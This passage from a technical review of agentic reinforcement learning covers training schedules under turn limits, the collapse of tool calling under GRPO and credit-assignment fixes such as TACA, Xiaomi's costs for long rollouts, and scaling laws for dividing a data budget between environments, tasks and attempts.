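| DeepCoder-MT | 29.2 → 38.1 | 59.0 → 61.2 | 31.5 → 45.5 | 66.5 → 66.8 |
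| BFCL | 2.5 → 8.5 | 30.2 → 30.8 | 3.8 → 10.5 | 45.0 → 47.2 |
| InterCode-SQL | 23.1 → 28.9 | 46.0 → 47.5 | 27.0 → 33.1 | 49.4 → 50.4 |

BudgetMix's average gain across GRPO, GiGPO and PPO was 7.5 points at a quarter of the limit, 5.3 at half and 4.0 at three quarters. With the full limit, it performed about as well as ordinary training. Ordinary training had made models worse under short limits, but BudgetMix made them better than untrained models. Part of this may just be practice at pacing, because the other models had never trained with a short limit. But pacing alone is unlikely to explain why single actions in DeepCoder-MT no longer got worse during training.

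Neither study compares the two schedules. ScalingInter seems better suited to a model that can't yet finish long tasks, and BudgetMix to an agent that must sometimes work quickly or can't undo its mistakes.

### Why tool use breaks down during training

Training on multi-step tasks can also destroy an agent's ability to call tools. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on 300 BFCL tasks. With GRPO alone, the average score fell from 3.5% to zero for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 12.5% to 1.5% for Qwen3-1.7B.

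The trouble started when training made some of the special markers that open a tool call or end a turn too probable, and they began to appear in ordinary replies. Eventually, the Qwen2.5 model wrote little more than a marker opening a tool call followed by one ending its turn. It could still use tools, because the damage was mostly to one way of writing calls. On ACEBench, a different test, it scored zero when calls had to follow the training format but 24.8% in another format, close to the untrained model's 26.0%.

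Hao and colleagues then tried several ways of adding correct examples.

| Training | BFCL, Qwen2.5 | BFCL, Qwen3 | ACEBench, same format, Qwen2.5 | ACEBench, new format, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 12.5% | 31.6% | 26.0% |
| GRPO only | 0% | 1.5% | 0% | 24.8% |
| Imitation only | 16.8% | 20.0% | 24.1% | 0% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 17.3% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% |
| GRPO alternating with correct solutions to failed tasks | 20.0% | 23.3% | 21.6% | 8.8% |
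| The same, plus written reflections on each attempt | 25.8% | 19.5% | 25.8% | 12.0% |

Alternating between reinforcement learning and imitation prevented the collapse in both models. Imitation before GRPO prevented it in only one, and adding correct trajectories to the GRPO groups didn't prevent it in either. Compared with imitation alone, the best alternating method scored 9 points higher on BFCL with Qwen2.5 and about 3 points higher with Qwen3. But every method that included imitation made the model worse on ACEBench, especially in the new format. What a model learns by imitation in one harness can similarly fail to carry over to another. Both models are very small and were trained on little data, so larger models may be more stable.

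*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) traces a slower decline to how outcome rewards are assigned to tool calls. Its main example is a 3-billion-parameter model that solves mathematics problems by writing and running code. The model's accuracy rose at first, then fell below that of a model trained without tools, while less and less of the code it wrote ran successfully.

Suppose one attempt solves a problem in two turns and includes 40 tokens of code, while another fails after four turns and includes 160 tokens of code. The version of GRPO in this study counts each attempt once per turn, which gives the successful attempt an advantage of +1.41 and the failed one −0.71. The total credit for code tokens is 40 × 1.41 − 160 × 0.71, or about −57. Training therefore discourages writing code overall, even if every program ran correctly and the failure came from a mistake in the reasoning. The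 total is negative whenever failed attempts contain more code per turn than successful ones.

Averaging the loss over all tokens adds to this, because it gives long attempts more weight and failed attempts tend to be long. In 73.6% of batches, this weighting turned the overall credit for tool calls from positive to negative. Models also tend to retry after an error, and if the final answer is wrong, even a successful retry gets a negative advantage.

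The proposed fix, transition-aware credit assignment (TACA), adds the same amount to the advantage of every tool token in a group, so that their average is no longer negative. In the example, the amount is 0.28, so the calls get +1.70 and −0.42. TACA also compares the average reward of attempts with and without tools on the same problem, to teach the model when a tool is worth using. Finally, it stores tool calls from attempts that ended correctly and trains the model to imitate them in later updates.

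On six mathematics tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 33.2% accuracy when trained with TACA and 28.6% with turn-level GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 43.5% with TACA and 39.9% with turn-level GRPO. Removing any one of TACA's three parts lowered the smaller model's average by about three percentage points. On WebShop, TACA reached a 67.2% success rate, compared with 56.8% for GRPO and 65.0% for GiGPO.

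In Hao and colleagues' experiments, the markers around tool calls became too probable, while in the mathematics experiments, training made tool calls less likely. These nearly opposite effects may be different failures, but in both cases it helped to keep showing the model correct calls during reinforcement learning. TACA did this with the model's own calls instead of outside demonstrations.

### The cost of long attempts

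Each step of Xiaomi's training run used 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts of roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. R1-Zero used 512 answers per step. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million for the larger model and $0.9 million for the smaller one. Generating attempts accounted for 43.8% of the larger model's cost, updating the weights for 43.5%, and grading for the rest. The published timeline covers 30 steps, and if that was the whole run, each attempt used in training cost about $3.50. Over the run, the larger model's score on DeepSWE rose from 58.4% to 72.6%, and the smaller one's from 48.7% to 65.7%.

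Attempts also take very different amounts of time. Across 25 of Xiaomi's data sources, the average duration varied 66-fold. If every update waited for the slowest attempt, much of the hardware would sit idle. Xiaomi instead uses *asynchronous* training, which generates attempts and updates the model in parallel. It also uses *partial rollouts*, in which the system pauses unfinished attempts once enough others have finished to fill a batch, updates the model, and then resumes the paused attempts with the new version.

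A resumed attempt therefore contains turns from more than one version of the model. To correct for this, the update weights each token by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. A token whose probability has risen from 20% to 30% gets a weight of 1.5. Xiaomi began by ignoring tokens with a weight below 0.2 or above 5, and adjusted these limits during the run. Resuming also takes extra computation, because updating the model makes its stored calculations for the earlier text out of date, so it has to process the whole history again.

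Short attempts finish first, so the first batch after a restart can contain too many of them. This also caused Xiaomi's system to wrongly estimate how much memory later attempts would need, which interrupted the run. Xiaomi now fills gaps in that batch with saved attempts from slow data sources. For the rest of training, it sets a target for each source and starts more attempts for sources where they take longer or where it discards more groups. Without such targets, a developer could collect varied tasks but train mostly on the quick ones.

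Long attempts also leave more time for something to break. If a server crashes while the agent is rebooking a flight, the attempt earns zero and GRPO makes whatever the agent had been doing less likely. Xiaomi's system tries to detect such failures and leave them out of the update.

Some attempts outgrow the model's *context window*, the amount of text it can read at once. Xiaomi extended its models' window to a million tokens. Harnesses also shorten the history by replacing older turns with a summary, which splits one attempt into several contexts. Sub-agents add more contexts. The trainer has to store each one as the model received it. If the trainer joined them into one long history, the update would adjust the model's responses as if the model had written them with access to text that wasn't in its context at the time.

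All the contexts in an attempt share its outcome reward, so credit assignment is a problem for summaries too. If the model leaves the customer's 11 o'clock limit out of a summary, it may book the wrong flight fifty turns later. The summary then gets the same negative advantage as every harmless turn around it.

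## Dividing a data budget between environments, tasks and attempts

A developer has to decide how to divide a data budget between new environments, new tasks and more attempts. Most experiments change two or three of these at once. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect of each separately in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. In their opening example, two training runs of Qwen3-8B used the same number of tokens and the same amount of computation but ended 14 percentage points apart because their data was divided differently.

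### Counting and varying the data

He and colleagues treat two environments as the same if they have the same tools, kinds of data, behaviour and way of checking success. A version of the airline that returns ten flights per page instead of the full list would be a new environment, but one with 300 more flights in the database would not. They treat two tasks as different if the vectors a language model produces from their descriptions are far enough apart. The number of attempts is the average number of rollouts per task-environment pair.

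In the main experiments, Qwen3-8B solved synthetic mathematics problems with a Python tool. The environments were versions of that tool. For example, one cleared its variables between calls, another kept them, and another cut its output to 200 characters. Each problem could run in 41 environments on average, so the researchers could add environments without adding problems.

The researchers varied the number of environments, tasks or attempts over a 32-fold range and held the other two fixed. Every run that varied environments or tasks used 256,000 pairings, eight attempts at each, and 1,000 updates, so the amount of practice stayed the same as variety increased. Adding attempts required more computation, and correcting for this made their benefit look even smaller.

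They measured the loss as $L = -\ln p$, where $p$ is the success rate on held-out tests. A success rate of 30% gives a loss of 1.20, and 50% gives 0.69. The fitted law is

$$L = L_\infty + A\,D_E^{-\alpha_E} + B\,D_T^{-\alpha_T} + C\,D_\tau^{-\alpha_\tau} + I$$

Here $D_E$, $D_T$ and $D_\tau$ are the numbers of environments, tasks and attempts, $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of data removes, and $I$ is a correction for environments and tasks affecting each other.

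| | Environments | Tasks | Attempts per pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range tested | 8 to 256 | 320 to 10,240 | 1 to 32 |
| Held at, when varying the others | 256 | 10,240 | 8 |
| Exponent | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Cut in its own term from doubling | 25% | 17% | 7% |

The order was the same for Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, for GRPO and PPO, and for software, web and app tasks. Across the published settings, the exponents ranged from 0.35 to 0.46 for environments, 0.21 to 0.28 for tasks and 0.09 to 0.13 for attempts.

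The gain from doubling a quantity depends on the size of its term as well as its exponent. With the published constants and the held values in the table, the terms for environments, tasks and attempts are about 0.35, 0.05 and 0.30. Doubling the environments would lower the loss by 0.086, doubling the tasks by 0.008 and doubling the attempts by 0.022. Doubling the attempts helps more than doubling the tasks, even though tasks have the larger exponent, because the task term is already very small at 10,240 tasks.

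He and colleagues also found that adding tasks gained almost nothing when there were few environments, and they conclude that a developer who keeps adding tasks to a small pool of environments will soon stop seeing improvement. But the effect is much weaker in their fitted correction. By the published constants, going from 320 to 10,240 tasks lowers the loss by 0.052 with 8 environments and by 0.062 with 256.

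*SWE-Mirror* (2025) is a possible counterexample. It has 60,000 bug-fixing tasks in only 40 software projects, yet still reports gains from a larger dataset. Forty projects may be enough for that many tasks to be useful.

### New worlds, new structures and new content

Outside mathematics, a new environment can be a different *world*, such as another code project, website or app, or it can have a different *structure* within the same world.

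| What changes | Airline example | Exponent | Cut from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | A hotel's booking system instead of the airline's | 0.44 | 26% |
| Structure | The same airline with different tools or error messages | 0.28 | 18% |
| Content only | The same airline and tools with different flights | 0.07 | 5% |

He and colleagues obtained the figure for content by keeping the environment's structure fixed and counting each new random seed as if it were a new environment. This figure does not measure the value of question-answer data, because a new mathematics problem normally counts as a new task, with an exponent of 0.26. The tasks in the main experiment were all mathematics problems with checkable answers, so the 0.26 estimates what new questions add for an agent with a tool.

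Most of the evidence for using more worlds comes from increasing their number while reducing the structures in each, with the total fixed at 64 environments. On software tasks, success on unseen projects rose from 18.0% with one project in 64 versions to 22.4% with two projects in 32 versions each, 25.2% with four in 16 each, and 26.1% with eight in eight each. App and web tasks showed similar gains. Adding worlds clearly helped, but the last doubling added less than a percentage point on software tasks, perhaps partly because each project by then had few versions.

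The software experiment with the most projects had only 11. Scale-SWE, introduced in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), has 100,000 tasks drawn from roughly 5,000 projects. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) describes 10,159 environments in which an agent has to rebuild a whole software project. Eleven projects are too few to show whether the exponent of 0.44 still holds at that scale.

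The generator from He and colleagues can make only 384 distinct structural combinations in each domain. To get more, a developer has to design new kinds of variation or find new worlds.

### What synthetic data is worth

To price generated data, He and colleagues calculated how much real data would produce the same loss:

$$L = f(D_{\text{real}} + \kappa\, D_{\text{synthetic}})$$

A discount $\kappa$ of 0.71 means that 100 real environments and 100 generated ones are worth about as much as 171 real ones. The researchers used the same generating model, filters and training for every method they compared.

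| Data and method | Discount, with equal amounts of real and synthetic | Best ratio of synthetic to real | Ratio at which success is 5% below real data alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments, Agent World Model | 0.71 | 2.4 | 9.4 |
| Tasks, AutoPlay | 0.54 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Attempts, SWiRL | 0.34 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

Their explanation is that generated environments are programs, so every call tests whether the code works. A generated task needs only a checkable reward, so it may be unlike anything a person would ask. Generated attempts are tested least against anything outside the model. As the synthetic share increased, the difference between synthetic and real data grew fastest for attempts, which is consistent with this explanation.

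The ratios are rough. For tasks, success reportedly fell 5% below the real-data baseline at a ratio of 3.4 but didn't fall to the baseline itself until 4.0. This is impossible, because a falling curve would reach the baseline before dropping below it. The ratios also show only when a mixture does worse than real data, not when generated data stops being useful. In *Agent-World*, agents kept improving, though by less each time, as the collection grew to 1,978 generated environments. The ratio of 1.4 doesn't limit how many attempts GRPO should make, since all of its attempts normally come from the model being trained.

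Synthetic data can also work better than real data if it is more varied. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares training Llama 3.1 8B on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training it on 20,000 synthetic ones of four kinds. The synthetic set led to better results on mathematics tests, which were outside the training domain, and raised the chance of solving a programming problem at least once in ten attempts.

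### A worked budget

He and colleagues put the cost of these methods at $4.10 per environment, $0.18 per task and $0.02 per attempt. Wang and colleagues reported about $0.57 per environment for Agent World Model, so the cost depends a lot on the generator. Before the main experiments, He and colleagues ran a smaller set with Qwen3-8B to choose a fixed value for each quantity. The table combines the success rates from these smaller experiments with the unit costs.

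| Doubling | Success | Extra cost | Points per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 to 256 environments | 30.4% → 31.2% | 128 × $4.10 = $525 | 1.5 |
| 5,120 to 10,240 tasks | 29.8% → 30.9% | 5,120 × $0.18 = $922 | 1.2 |
| 4 to 8 attempts at 256,000 pairings | 28.6% → 30.6% | 1,024,000 × $0.02 = $20,480 | 0.1 |

Adding environments and adding tasks give about the same improvement here for the amount of data they require. Adding attempts gains the most points but seems a very inefficient use of data, because one more attempt at every pairing of environment and task means 256,000 more attempts.

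That conclusion depends on the price of $0.02 per attempt, which seems too high for mathematics attempts of about 2,600 tokens. He and colleagues also report that each setting in their main experiments took at most 20 GPU-hours, or $50 at their hourly rate. If so, the extra million attempts would cost less than $50 and be the best buy of the three. By contrast, an attempt at a long task in Xiaomi's training run cost about $3.50, so developers of long-running agents have much more reason to economize on attempts. One way is to reward intermediate steps. In He and colleagues' experiments, adding at least three checkable signals to each attempt had the same effect as making 1.4 to 2.1 times as many attempts.

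The success rates in the table raise a more serious doubt about the law itself. Success rose from 28.1% to 31.2% as the number of environments increased from 64 to 256. The paper separately reports how steeply the loss fell between neighbouring points of the main experiment, without fitting a curve. At those slopes, success would have risen from 28.1% to about 47% over the same range. The model and the type of problem were the same, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. In the smaller set of runs, an eightfold increase in environments added 3.4 percentage points to success, compared with 3.3 for tasks and 2.6 for attempts (from 4 to 32), so the clear order of the exponents almost disappears.

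The best purchase also changes with the type of work. On software, web and app tasks, new structures and new tasks have similar exponents, but a new structure costs 23 times as much as a new task, so He and colleagues recommend buying tasks first. They calculate that a new world is the best purchase if it costs less than about $40, but concede that a real code project with working tests probably costs more.

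### The recipe and its test

He and colleagues use their law to work out how to divide a larger budget. For a total budget $C$, the number of environments should grow as $C^{0.34}$, tasks as $C^{0.27}$, attempts as $C^{0.13}$ and the size of the model as $C^{0.26}$. With 32 times the budget, a developer would use 3.2 times as many environments, 2.5 times as many tasks, 1.6 times as many attempts and a model 2.5 times as large.

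These growth rates don't follow from the paper's equations. Its cost formula adds the four costs together, so increasing them by these amounts would raise total spending at most 3.2-fold and leave most of a 32-fold budget unspent. The derivation in its appendix also implies the opposite order, with attempts growing fastest. Extra environments help more than extra attempts at first, but their benefit shrinks faster as more are added. A developer with more money should therefore gradually spend a larger share on attempts, even if environments still take most of the budget.

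The test at larger scale is better evidence, because it compares real training runs. Qwen3-14B reached 51.3% when trained on 500 environments and 9,800 tasks with 30 attempts per pairing. Using the same budget almost entirely on attempts gave 42.9%, and an allocation that treated all three kinds of data as equally valuable gave 47.3%. With an eighth of this budget or less, the three allocations scored within about a point of each other.

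The 8.4-point gap probably overstates the value of variety. The attempts-only allocation also kept the model small, according to He and colleagues, so model size may explain some of the gap. And only 384 of the 500 environments had distinct structures. The test supports the claim that attempts can't replace variety, but it doesn't show that these proportions are best.

For software tasks, He and colleagues recommend growth rates of 0.28 for environments and 0.29 for tasks. They regard these rates as indistinguishable, so they don't claim that environments deserve the largest share. The rates take into account that attempts average 18 steps, that checking one takes 41 seconds, and that 19% of attempts fail for technical reasons.

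### Other scaling studies

The main rival to this law comes from Apple. For *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) generated 458,752 tasks in 64 simulated apps and trained 849 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters on different selections of those tasks. Reinforcement learning would have taken too much compute for so many runs, so each model imitated a stronger model's successful attempts, one per task. The study therefore doesn't measure the value of extra attempts at the same task.

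Szot and colleagues found that the best division changes with the budget. For a 9-billion-parameter model, 8 apps were best with 64 to 512 tasks, and 64 apps were clearly best from 4,096 tasks. They saw a similar change with another group's data, where 32 apps overtook 16 at 1,024 tasks. He and colleagues didn't find an advantage for a small number of environments, possibly because they could run the same task in a new environment. Each of Apple's tasks belonged to one app, so adding apps left fewer tasks in each.

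Szot and colleagues also repeated some tasks with a different starting database, which He and colleagues would call new content. One database per task was best with up to 512 training examples, two were best up to 4,096, and four were best beyond that. At large budgets, a new database for an old request helped more than a new request, which is hard to reconcile with an exponent of 0.07. But Szot and colleagues' models learned by imitation, and finding the right records in a database was a large part of their tasks.

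Their fitted law is

$$\hat P = \sigma\bigl(c_0 + c_A \log_2(A S D)\bigr)\;\sigma\bigl(b_0 + b_T \log_2 T\bigr)^{\nu}$$

where $A$ is the number of apps, $S$ the number of databases per task, $D$ the amount of irrelevant data in each database, and $T$ the number of tasks per app. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Variety sets the highest score a model can reach, and tasks determine how close it gets. On the largest runs, which the researchers had left out of the fit, the average error was 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.171 for a law based only on the number of tasks.

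They then compared two ways of using 32,768 tasks. AppWorld is a test in which an agent carries out everyday jobs across several apps.

| Training data | AppWorld, 4B | AppWorld, 9B | AppWorld, 27B | BFCL, 4B | BFCL, 9B | BFCL, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 26.4% | 61.5% | 27.3% | 39.3% | 54.4% |
| 32 apps, 1,024 tasks each | 38.4% | 53.0% | 73.8% | 44.9% | 47.5% | 59.6% |
| 64 apps, 128 tasks each, four databases per task | 45.0% | 56.2% | 74.1% | 48.8% | 49.9% | 61.5% |

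Models trained on the varied data did better every time, but their lead on AppWorld shrank from 6.6 points for the smallest model to 0.3 for the largest. The varied databases also contained more irrelevant records, so three things differed at once in this comparison. Training on the less varied data was enough to produce most of the improvement over the untrained models.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary mathematics questions and reduced the number of different questions while keeping the total amount of practice fixed. Repeating a smaller set up to 25 times did no significant harm, but repeating it 100 times led to overfitting. The result for 25 repetitions may be compatible with He and colleagues' law. Under that law, dividing the number of tasks by 25 would more than double the task term, but the term is so small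 that, by their constants, cutting 10,240 tasks to about 410 would only lower success from 30% to about 28%.

In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared ways to divide a fixed budget of attempts between problems per update, attempts per problem, and number of updates. The best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off, at 512 for a set of 6,000 fairly easy problems and at 256 for a set of 500. Learning one problem can undo progress on another, and Cheng and colleagues found that more attempts per problem made progress more even across problems. He and colleagues used at most 48 attempts. Extra attempts may be the least effective use of an agent's data budget, but still be worth making in much larger numbers when they are short and take little compute.

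In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained agents on up to 200 environments presented as images, and found that adding environments sometimes lowered performance when total computation was fixed. Models each trained on a single environment averaged 48.4, while one model trained on the mixture averaged 43.2. When text replaced the images, the loss from mixing was under one point. A set of 30 environments, chosen to cover many abilities without pulling the model in conflicting directions, could outperform all 200, much as 18 balanced harnesses did better than 243.

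None of these studies measures harnesses or users as a separate part of the budget. Bai and colleagues' division would class some of He and colleagues' new structures as harness changes, such as a tool that cuts off its output or a different format for editing files. Changing the harness around existing environments may therefore give part of the return on environments. Szot and colleagues made every request complete and unambiguous, and He and colleagues' test domains include no simulated customer. In their count, a vague request and a complete one for the same flight change could be one task or two, depending on how similar the wording is, although the agent has to handle them differently.
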